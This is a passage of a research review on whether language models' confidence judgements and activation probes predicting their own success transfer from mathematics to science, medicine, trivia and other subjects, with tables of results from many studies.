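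The researchers conclude that calibration is a transferable skill, independent of factual knowledge. The ranking result gives this some support, but the calibration result is weaker evidence than it seems. The trained model had an accuracy of 5.8% and a calibration error of 0.459, so it probably claimed to be about 50% sure on average. If it had ignored the questions and always stated 6%, its Brier score would have been about 0.05, which is better than the 0.34 it achieved. Its calibration error was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the researchers point out, but Gemini got more than half of the questions right.

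Some of the improvement on SimpleQA might come from the extra mathematics training and not from the confidence reward. Rewarding the same model only for correct answers raised the AUROC of its stated confidence on BeyondAIME from 0.715 to 0.786, but Wu and colleagues don't report how that model's stated confidence did on SimpleQA.

### From mathematics to graduate-level science

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) used the same reward in an earlier method called RLCR. That study trained some models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. RLCR did better than other methods on average, but its calibration varied considerably across unfamiliar datasets.

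In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested whether confidence learned through RLCR in mathematics carries over to science. They trained on 30,000 problems from Big-Math and tested on 448 graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions from GPQA. Their own method, RL-ARC, has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalizes any gap between the two ratings when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

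The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows:

| Training | AUROC, Big-Math | Calibration error, Big-Math | AUROC, GPQA | Calibration error, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Correct answers only | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| RL-ARC | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

In mathematics, RLCR and RL-ARC both turned a nearly useless confidence signal into a good one. In science, they improved calibration, but discrimination was no better than before training. However, they prevented the harm that ordinary training for correct answers did to confidence in science.

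The results for the other two models are inconclusive. With RLCR, discrimination on GPQA improved from 0.55 to 0.62 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, though the model's accuracy fell from 67% to 57%. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at about 0.53, but its discrimination in mathematics had barely improved either (from 0.55 before training to 0.59 after), so there was little to transfer.

Better calibration in a new subject can simply mean that a model has become less confident about everything. Lee and Lee tested this by shuffling the confidences of the RL-ARC version of Qwen2.5-7B among its answers, which broke the link between each confidence and its question. Across six benchmarks outside mathematics, the Brier score was 0.50 after ordinary training, 0.26 with RL-ARC's real confidences and 0.27 with the shuffled ones. Almost all of the improvement remained after shuffling, so very little of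 it came from telling questions apart. The small difference does support Lee and Lee's conclusion that the improvement isn't only due to a change in the overall spread of confidence.

Qwen2.5-7B was also trained on HotpotQA and tested on mathematics. On GSM8K, RL-ARC had an AUROC of 0.65 after this training, compared with 0.57 after training on mathematics. RLCR had 0.57 after training on HotpotQA and 0.64 after training on mathematics. Training on mathematics gave no consistent advantage, though this is the model that learned little about distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

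### Imitation or reward

The training method matters as well as the subject. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that models start out using only a few high confidence values, even for wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward values that a model produces, so a model that almost never gives 30% as its confidence rarely has a chance to learn when 30% would be right.

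To fix this, they add a round of supervised fine-tuning, called CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each mathematics problem and give each answer a confidence target halfway between the problem's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3.

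The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks and on eight others, mostly factual questions and reading comprehension:

| Training, all on mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other benchmarks | Calibration error, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.799 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR alone | 0.824 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

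Supervised fine-tuning alone improved calibration both in mathematics and elsewhere, but it improved discrimination only in mathematics and made it worse elsewhere. Judged by calibration error alone, this would have looked like successful transfer. RLCR improved discrimination in both, but the gain outside mathematics was about a third as large. Combining the two stages worked best. The four other reinforcement learning methods in the study also had better discrimination and calibration, in mathematics and elsewhere, when CalibSFT came first. None of the benchmarks outside mathematics was a science exam.

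### From general subjects to medicine and law

The effects of supervised fine-tuning carried over better in an earlier study with more varied training data. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA, separately and together.

For each training question, the researchers sampled ten answers and counted how many matched the most common one. The target confidence was how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, plus a little random noise. For example, if questions where eight of the ten answers matched were right 35% of the time, the target would be about 0.35. The models learned to reply with an answer followed by their confidence in it.

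After training on all three sets, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal ones, though the legal improvement was not statistically significant. Llama's rose from 0.54 to 0.71 in medicine and from 0.60 to 0.64 in law. Accuracy changed little, so the models had mainly become better at judging their answers. Neither model had trained on the medical or legal test sets, but MMLU-Pro includes health and law questions, so these subjects were not entirely new.

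Training on one set at a time gives a stricter test. The table shows AUROC on new questions:

| Trained on | GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-Pro | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Training on school mathematics gave both models more than half of the improvement on MMLU-Pro that they got from training on MMLU-Pro itself. In the other direction, GPT-4.1-mini got about a third of the possible improvement and Llama about a seventh. This is a little surprising, because MMLU-Pro contains mathematics questions and GSM8K contains no physics, law or history. (GPT-4.1-mini's score of 0.63 after trivia training is hard to interpret, since its accuracy on GSM8K had dropped from 21% to 6%.)

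Calibration improved greatly in nearly all of these tests, but the test sets made that easy. The researchers had removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, which left mostly questions that the untrained models got wrong while claiming to be about 90% sure, so any general drop in confidence would have improved calibration. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, both models were already right about 80% of the time, and their calibration got worse (from 0.10 to 0.18 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.08 to 0.18 for Llama). The models may have learned partly to express less confidence in general, which helps only when they are usually wrong.

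### Changing the task and keeping the subject

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models compare two questions and choose the one they were more likely to answer correctly. If a model has a single internal measure of confidence, it should be able to use it for both tasks, so training on one should help with the other.

Training on one task mostly didn't improve the model's confidence on the other. After GPT-4.1-mini trained on comparisons, the AUROC of its confidence in single answers fell from 0.71 to 0.69 in medicine and stayed at 0.58 in law. Training on single answers didn't help comparisons much either. The researchers scored each choice by whether the model had picked the question on which its sampled answers agreed more. This score stayed at 0.67 in medicine and fell from 0.55 to 0.50 in law. The one clear exception was in medicine. When the model could answer only one of two questions,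 it picked that question 74% of the time after training, up from 66%.

Training on single answers and comparisons together raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for single answers to 0.79 in medicine and 0.66 in law, higher than after training on single answers alone. Llama's confidence in single answers improved too, but its comparisons were slightly worse than after comparison training alone.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found a similar limit with a different kind of self-knowledge. They trained models to predict simple properties of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33% to 49% on new kinds of prompts, but the properties were the same ones it had trained on. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained on the same examples of Llama's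 behavior. This suggests that Llama used information about itself that the examples did not contain.

On a broader set of tests of what models know about themselves, the trained models improved consistently only on a token-prediction task that resembled their training. They also did no better than simple guessing at predicting properties of long replies, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its reply by internally simulating the first word or so, which can't work for a long reply. If they are right, models would have serious difficulty judging mathematics problems in advance, because a solution can run to thousands of words. But the study didn't test whether the trained models could predict their own success at solving problems.

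### Subject, form or an existing answer?

The improvements in AUROC can be compared across the studies that trained post-answer confidence:

| Study and model | Trained on | Tested on | Improvement in training subject | Improvement in new subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | SimpleQA | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | 0.23 | 0.10 |
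| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B with RLCR | Mathematics | Facts and reading | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B with RL-ARC | Mathematics | GPQA | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Confidence always improved less in the new subject than in the training subject, so subject matters. But the gap doesn't follow any obvious measure of how different the subjects are. The obscure facts in SimpleQA seem further from mathematics than the physics in GPQA does, yet SimpleQA showed the largest improvement in a new subject and GPQA the smallest.

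The starting AUROC may explain part of this. Wu and colleagues' model began at 0.56 on SimpleQA, close to guessing, while Lee and Lee's Qwen3-8B began at 0.63 on both SimpleQA and GPQA. After training with RLCR, which uses the same reward as Wu and colleagues' method, Qwen3-8B's AUROC on SimpleQA fell slightly to 0.60. It was also 0.60 when Lee and Lee used a version of Wu and colleagues' method that combines confidences stated throughout the reasoning. So the success on SimpleQA may not hold for other models.

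The form of the judgement seems to matter at least as much. The best evidence comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who tested how well single-answer confidence and comparisons each transferred between GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. For GPT-4.1-mini, training on GSM8K raised the AUROC of single-answer confidence on MMLU-Pro from 0.52 to 0.62. For comparisons, the same transfer raised the score only from 0.57 to 0.59, whereas training on MMLU-Pro comparisons raised it to 0.72. In the reverse direction, from MMLU-Pro to GSM8K, single-answer confidence improved by 0.08 and comparisons by 0.01. Llama's comparisons improved from 0.55 to 0.61 in the transfer from GSM8K to MMLU-Pro, but did not improve in the reverse direction.

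The two tasks also differ in timing. The model states its confidence after answering in the single-question task, but in the comparison task it chooses between the questions before answering either. Comparisons may transfer poorly because the model has to compare questions, or because it has no answer to examine yet. The P(IK) results show that a pre-answer judgement can transfer, at least in ranking, so an existing answer isn't necessary. But P(IK) came from an extra output added to the model, not from a written reply, and the study had no post-answer version with the same training for comparison.

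The evidence is therefore mixed on whether self-assessment is tied to its subject. Wu and colleagues' results, the P(IK) results on arithmetic, and Steyvers and colleagues' single-answer results are evidence against it. Lee and Lee's discrimination results on GPQA support it, as does the loss of discrimination that Wang and colleagues saw after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics alone. The failures to transfer between tasks, including those Binder and colleagues found, aren't direct evidence either way, because the model had to make a different kind of judgement.

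Most of the encouraging evidence here comes from models that had already written an answer, so it applies only indirectly to a model that must choose between solving a problem itself and delegating it, as the models in Yang and colleagues' study do. To find out how much this difference matters, researchers would need to train the same model to state the same kind of probability before and after answering, and test both estimates in a new subject.

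## Evidence from inside the model: do success signals share a direction across subjects?

A probe tests whether a model's internal activations already predict its success on a problem, whether or not the model expresses that prediction. Unlike training a model to judge itself, probing doesn't change the model, and the result doesn't depend on how the model has learned to word its judgement. If one internal signal predicted success in every subject, a probe trained on mathematics would also predict success in science.

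### How a probe reads a prediction

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation, a list of several thousand numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The activation at the last token of a question can reflect the whole question, and the model computes it before producing the first word of its answer. A pre-answer probe uses only this activation.

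The simplest kind is the difference-of-means probe. Researchers record the activation h for each of many questions, let the model answer them, and mark the answers. They then average the activations for the questions the model got right (μ_true) and for those it got wrong (μ_false), and subtract:

w = μ_true − μ_false.

The result is a direction that points from typical failures towards typical successes. To score a new question, they measure how far its activation lies along this direction, starting from the midpoint μ between the two averages:

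score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖.

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A higher score predicts a better chance of success.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and in trivia they averaged (3, 1) for successes and (1, 1) for failures. Then w is (2, 0), the midpoint is (2, 1), and the score is the first number minus 2. If the averages in another subject are (8, 1) for successes and (6, 1) for failures, the trivia probe still ranks questions correctly, but a cutoff at zero would predict success for nearly all of them. If the averages are instead (2, 3) and (2, 1), the trivia probe is useless, although a probe trained in that subject would work well by using the second number. So when a probe fails in a new subject, the subject may still have a signal, and researchers have to train another probe there to find out.

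### From trivia to arithmetic, but not to word problems

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, applied this method to six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They learned each model's direction from TriviaQA and tested it on three narrower sets of facts: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic gold medal. They also tested it on simple arithmetic, such as 531 times 955, and on GSM8K. A separate set of 10,000 trivia questions determined which layer to use. The table shows AUROC:

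| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Medals | Simple arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
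| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

For five of the six models, the trivia direction worked better on simple arithmetic than on trivia. On GSM8K it was close to chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC was 0.826 on trivia, 0.880 on cities and 0.835 on arithmetic, but 0.499 on GSM8K. So the direction carries over to simple arithmetic but not to math problems that take several steps.

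The direction also seems to capture something about the model, not only the wording of the question. Classifiers trained on another company's numerical summary of each question's text did about as well as the probe on trivia, but scored only between 0.34 and 0.53 on arithmetic. Llama 3.3 70B's confidence, stated before it answered, was a better signal than the probe on the arithmetic questions, with an AUROC of 0.913.

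The GSM8K result calls for caution because the models answered without showing any working. The three examples in the prompt gave only a final number, and the models solved just 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems. In later tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, where models could write out their solutions, the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 69%. The labels in *No Answer Needed* therefore record whether a model can do multi-step arithmetic without writing out the steps, which is not how anyone would normally use it.

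The choice of layer also matters. For Llama 3.3 70B, the method worked best on trivia at layer 76 of 80, but switching to layer 32 raised its AUROC on GSM8K from 0.499 to 0.625. Choosing the best layer for each dataset in this way gave AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.68 across the six models. These scores are still weak, and they are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the layers after seeing the results.

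A direction trained on GSM8K itself can partly predict which of its problems a model will solve. When its scores were turned into yes-or-no predictions, accuracy was 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the trivia direction. (These accuracies appear to give successes and failures equal weight, since always predicting failure would otherwise score far above 0.50.) For four of the models, success on questions about Olympic medals was about as hard to predict as success on GSM8K, even with a direction trained on the medal questions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the trivia direction did slightly worse on medals than on GSM8K, so success on factual questions can also be hard to predict.

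Some directions ranked questions well but classified them poorly with a cutoff chosen on the training data. For Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia direction ranked arithmetic questions well, but its accuracy on them was only 0.52. A direction and cutoff learned from arithmetic reached 0.94. Ministral 8B had the same problem with cities, where AUROC was 0.840 but accuracy was 0.50.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also compared the directions learned from different datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most directions from the smaller datasets were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions were cities and people, which were also closer to the trivia direction. This suggests that a direction learned from a narrow dataset reflects cues specific to that dataset. But nearly perpendicular directions can still transfer. The trivia direction predicted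 success in arithmetic very well, even though arithmetic was not among the exceptions. A small overlap can be enough if solved and failed questions differ a lot along the shared part.

### Probes trained on mathematics

A probe trained on mathematics can predict success in mathematics fairly well if the test problems resemble the training problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their probes by logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best predict the labels rather than just subtracting averages, and tried every layer and several token positions. On 5,000 competition problems from MATH, the probes reached an AUROC of around 0.85 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Some of this performance comes from the wording of the problems, since a classifier that saw only word frequencies reached 0.76 to 0.78.

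The researchers report that the signal weakens as a model reasons for longer. They ran GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning levels and predicted whether the majority answer from five attempts would be correct. From the low to the high level, average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A small neural network, which can combine activations non-linearly, reached 0.76 at the high level.

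The average covers three test sets, and they behave very differently:

| Test set | Problems | AUROC, low reasoning | AUROC, medium | AUROC, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

On MATH, where accuracy rose, AUROC didn't fall. Most of the drop in average AUROC comes from AIME. At high reasoning, the model failed only two of the 30 AIME problems, so AUROC there depends entirely on where the probe ranked those two. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The recovery with the neural network comes from the same two problems. The network raised AUROC on AIME from 0.375 to 0.858 but lowered it slightly on MATH and GSM8K.

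Better evidence that longer reasoning hides the signal is the drop in AUROC from 0.793 to 0.691 on 2,975 problems from the AMC, a school math competition. The neural network did not help there, since its predictions of the model's success rate at high reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on programming problems, where AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.91, but they did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code. They did move probes between mathematics datasets. The table shows AUROC, with the score of a probe trained on the test set's own subject matter in brackets:

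| Model | Trained on MATH, tested on GSM8K | Trained on GSM8K, tested on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.720 (0.767) | 0.794 (0.846) |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 0.515 (0.640) | 0.589 (0.739) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.710 (0.761) | 0.662 (0.845) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.725 (0.629) | 0.540 (0.850) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.692 (0.686) | 0.656 (0.860) |

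Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which writes fairly short solutions, lost about 0.05 in each direction between GSM8K and MATH. The two models that reason at length lost much more when moving from GSM8K to MATH. For the DeepSeek model, a probe trained on MATH was almost useless on GSM8K, with an AUROC similar to those of the trivia directions. Because probes can transfer poorly even between two mathematics datasets, a failure to transfer between trivia and GSM8K doesn't by itself show that facts and mathematics have separate signals.

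### Reading the reasoning as it unfolds

Some probes read activations while the model works through a problem. They use more evidence than a pre-answer probe, so their results don't apply directly to decisions made in advance, but they show whether signs of success look alike in different kinds of problems.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that often reach an answer, doubt it and try again. They split each reasoning text at words such as "wait", had another model extract and grade the answer in each part, and trained a probe to predict whether the answer was correct from the activation at the end of the part. The table shows results for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B, with AUROC first and calibration error in brackets. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

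| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Transfer between GSM8K and MATH was nearly complete. The MATH probe scored low on logic, but it came within 0.04 of a probe trained on logic, which reached only 0.67. The logic probe was better at ranking problems in mathematics than in logic, but its probabilities for mathematics were badly off, with calibration errors of 0.17 to 0.31.

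*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also found good transfer between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. Its probe is used during the reasoning to decide whether the model should give up. Trained on either set, the probe beat every baseline on the other, and it lost almost no performance when moved from GSM8K to the harder problems. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that each dataset needs its own probe, at least once the model has started working on a problem.

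In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes in a probe's prediction over time help predict wrong answers. They ran the probe after every token and trained a second classifier on features of the resulting curve, such as its average, trend and volatility. When trained and tested on the same dataset, this classifier improved AUROC over the original probe by 0.20 on GSM8K and 0.06 on MATH. But when it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other, it showed no gain in either direction for the five Qwen and Llama models.

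Two Gemma models did gain on GSM8K, by 0.24 and 0.57. These gains are less impressive because the original probes were weakest for these two models. The lowest AUROC on GSM8K was 0.31, and reversing that probe's predictions would have given 0.69. Transfer also worked better from GSM8K to MATH than from MATH to GSM8K. Compared with training on the test dataset, learning the features on MATH lowered the score on GSM8K by 0.187, while learning them on GSM8K lowered the score on MATH by only 0.033.

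How activations are represented can make a large difference to transfer. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes on MATH and tested them on GSM8K, after the model had written 128 tokens of its answer. A standard probe had an AUROC of 0.63 and a probe using "anchored" representations reached 0.75, so at least part of the standard probe's failure was avoidable. Anchored representations describe an activation by its similarity to reference examples.

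### From mathematics to science

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to testing this directly. It applied error probes trained on MATH to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. AUROC was 0.54 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.55 for a 7-billion-parameter one (0.5 is chance). Probes trained on ARC reached 0.63 to 0.69, so the MATH-trained probes missed most of the signal available in science.

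The study concludes that errors in the two domains occupy different directions. That is plausible, but changing datasets within mathematics can cause a similar loss, as happened with the DeepSeek model. The probes also read the model's reasoning, so the study doesn't test judgement before answering. ARC questions depend more on school knowledge and common sense than on the calculations common in physics exams.

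In science, pre-answer probes detect little signal even when they are trained and tested on the same subject. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on the unchanged activations of Qwen3 models after the models had read a question, separately for mathematics and for science. Macro-F1 for the two models tested was 0.70 and 0.71 in mathematics, but only 0.55 and 0.56 in science. For Qwen3-4B, the classifier beat random decisions by 0.24 in mathematics and by 0.06 in science.

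These scores don't measure transfer, because each probe was trained and tested on a single subject. The subjects are also hard to compare, since their label rules differ and the mathematics classifier could score higher by recognizing AIME problems. On science questions, a probe trained on mathematics would have only a low baseline to beat. That low baseline doesn't show that science questions are inherently unpredictable, because the policies trained to write out a decision reached 0.66 and 0.67 on the same questions.

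Other studies compare science with general knowledge instead of mathematics. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on common-sense questions, factual claims, and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models, while probes trained on SciQ reached 0.63 to 0.96. The study calls this a failure "of orientation, not of absence", as in the two-number example when success depends on the second number.

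In the same study, transferred probes did worse than chance on HaluEval, a test of made-up content. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 there, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99.

Directions for science and general academic knowledge seem more closely related. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), the directions for ARC and MMLU had cosine similarities of 0.04 to 0.31, and probes transferred between them with some success. A direction for choosing plausible sentence endings transferred negatively. The paper argues that models therefore have no single direction for correctness. This argument is convincing, but the low similarities may exaggerate how separate the directions are. Some tasks had as few as 50 examples, so two noisy estimates of the same direction could look quite different.

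*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) tested pre-answer probes within one scientific field, medicine. It used the small model Gemma-3-4B and nine collections of medical questions, ranging from licensing exams to patient forums. Probes averaged an AUROC of 0.624 on the collection they were trained on and 0.558 on the others, with results for individual pairs ranging from 0.378 to 0.808. Probes did not transfer between medical questions and reading comprehension, where the answer is in a given passage. The averages there were 0.500 and 0.489, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

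Training on eight medical collections and testing on the ninth gave an AUROC of 0.627, close to the 0.636 from training on the ninth itself. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that more varied training improved P(IK) on new problems. Some of the remaining loss came from the probes having too many inputs for the amount of training data, since each activation had 2,560 numbers and each collection supplied only about 325 training questions. Keeping 250 of the numbers raised AUROC to 0.689, and even 250 chosen at random gave 0.677.

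*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that a probe using a single linear direction misses some of the signal that transfers between sets of facts. A few dozen directions were enough to predict correctness on trivia, but transfer to PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts, dropped sharply when the probe used fewer than 256. The failure of a single direction to transfer, as in *No Answer Needed*, is therefore weaker evidence of separate signals than it first appears.

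Most of this work tests factual recall instead of the science problems needed for a comparison with mathematics. Working out the yield of a chemical reaction has little in common with naming the country a city is in, because it takes both recalled facts and several steps of calculation. If transfer really fails at multi-step reasoning, a probe trained on mathematics might do better on such problems than on factual ones. None of these studies trained a pre-answer probe on mathematics and tested it on science problems that need calculation, or did the reverse.

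### Readable does not mean used

A probe shows what someone can predict from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. In one example from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Qwen2.5-3B rated its confidence 5 out of 5 for both a correct solution and a wrong one. The probe's estimated chance of an error was 0.004 for the correct solution and 0.932 for the wrong one. The paper describes the signal as diagnostic rather than causal.

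*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined this separation by extracting ten directions that predict how likely a model is to be right and ten that predict the confidence it states. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, which is close to the roughly 79 degrees expected between randomly chosen sets. The model's stated confidence therefore seems to have little to do with the internal signal that predicts its accuracy.

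Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in behavior. The model kept reasoning after its activations already indicated that its answer was right. Stopping the model as soon as their probe predicted with high confidence that an answer was correct shortened its output by up to 24% without lowering accuracy.

However, some models in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' tests occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer. Those questions had the lowest scores along the trivia direction, lower than questions the models attempted and got wrong. The direction may be connected to whatever makes a model decline to answer. But this is a correlation, and the researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the replies changed too.

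It is also unclear how far these results apply to current models. Probing requires access to a model's internals, so these studies leave out the strongest proprietary systems, and most of the models they test have fewer than 35 billion parameters. The directions found in Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, transferred between more pairs of datasets than those found in the smaller models, which suggests that scale may help. But newer models also tend to reason for longer, and longer reasoning made success on the AMC problems harder to predict in advance.

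## Why a judgement learned in one subject may fail in another

A model might judge its own ability accurately in mathematics but poorly in science for several reasons. It may have learned what hard mathematics looks like but little about its own ability. Its failures may also have different causes, such as missing facts in science and calculation errors in mathematics. It may trust itself only on problems similar to those it has memorised. The tests in the two subjects may also differ so much that sound self-assessment appears poor in science. All of these explanations could be partly true, but they make different predictions.

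### A misplaced cutoff or a lost ranking

A low Macro-F1 after a change of subject can have two causes, and only one of them is easy to fix. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.5 to 0.7 to mathematics problems it can solve and 0.2 to 0.4 to those it can't, so a cutoff of 0.45 separates them perfectly. In science, every score is 0.3 higher, so solvable questions get 0.8 to 1.0 and the others get 0.5 to 0.7. Solvable questions still score higher than the others, so AUROC is still 1. But every score is above 0.45, so the model predicts that it can solve every question. If it can solve only half of them, its Macro-F1 falls from 1 to 0.33. A few labelled science questions would be enough to move the cutoff to about 0.75, which would bring Macro-F1 back to 1.

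Now suppose that solvable and unsolvable science questions are equally likely to get any score between 0.2 and 0.7, so the scores no longer rank one kind above the other. AUROC is 0.5, and questions above any cutoff are no more likely to be solvable than those below it. Moving the cutoff changes how many questions the model delegates but not how well it chooses them, so its expected Macro-F1 never exceeds 0.50. Labelled science questions would help only if there were enough to train a new judgement.

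*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of the fixable kind. Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether answers from eight models were correct. On a dataset it had not trained on, it ranked answers better than a predictor trained on that dataset. It needed an adjustment to match the other predictor's calibration and accuracy, but this used only 5% of the new data, or about 700 graded answers. Qwen3-8B read the answer as well as the question, so a judgement made before answering may be harder to repair.

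The probes trained on trivia failed in both ways. For Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia probe ranked arithmetic questions well but had a badly placed cutoff, and it ranked GSM8K questions no better than chance.

Yang and colleagues also tested models trained on mathematics on science questions. Qwen3-4B had a Macro-F1 of 0.51 there, compared with 0.64 after training on science. They report only Macro-F1 for this test, so it isn't clear which kind of failure caused the drop. When they used self-assessment to select training examples, they scored each example by the probability the model gave to "delegate" over "self-solve". Calculating AUROC from the same kind of probability would show whether the ranking still holds for science problems.

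### Difficulty or self-knowledge?

A model could learn to delegate mathematics problems that have olympiad phrasing or unusual notation. These signs would be little help with a biology question. If models learn this way, their decisions should predict other models' failures about as well as their own, and should get worse wherever hard questions look different.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes how easily a predictor can learn such shortcuts. If a model makes more errors in some domains than in others, a predictor can base its predictions on the topic. It can also use the form of the question, for example by always predicting success on questions with only two options. Neither shortcut requires information about the model's knowledge.

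Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models' descriptions of themselves are mostly generic. They used nine evaluations to measure how often nine models did things like give in to pushback or lie under pressure, and asked each model to predict its own rates. When a model was given a record of its own past behavior, its predictions correlated with its actual behavior at 0.19 on average. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, predicted that behavior better from the same record, with a correlation of 0.28.

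Only one of the nine evaluations measured problem-solving. It asked models to predict their accuracy in different MMLU subjects. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with their real accuracy when they could see the exact questions, and 0.40 when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead. Naming the model raised the predicted accuracy but didn't make the predictions much more informative.

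However, there was almost nothing model-specific to predict in that evaluation. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of the variation as

1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between a model's results and the average of other models' results, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For accuracy across MMLU subjects, this share was only about 0.04, because models largely agree on which subjects are hard. But two models can both find physics harder than geography and still fail on different physics questions. The study is therefore good evidence that general self-descriptions are generic, but weak evidence about whether a model can pick out the individual questions it will fail.

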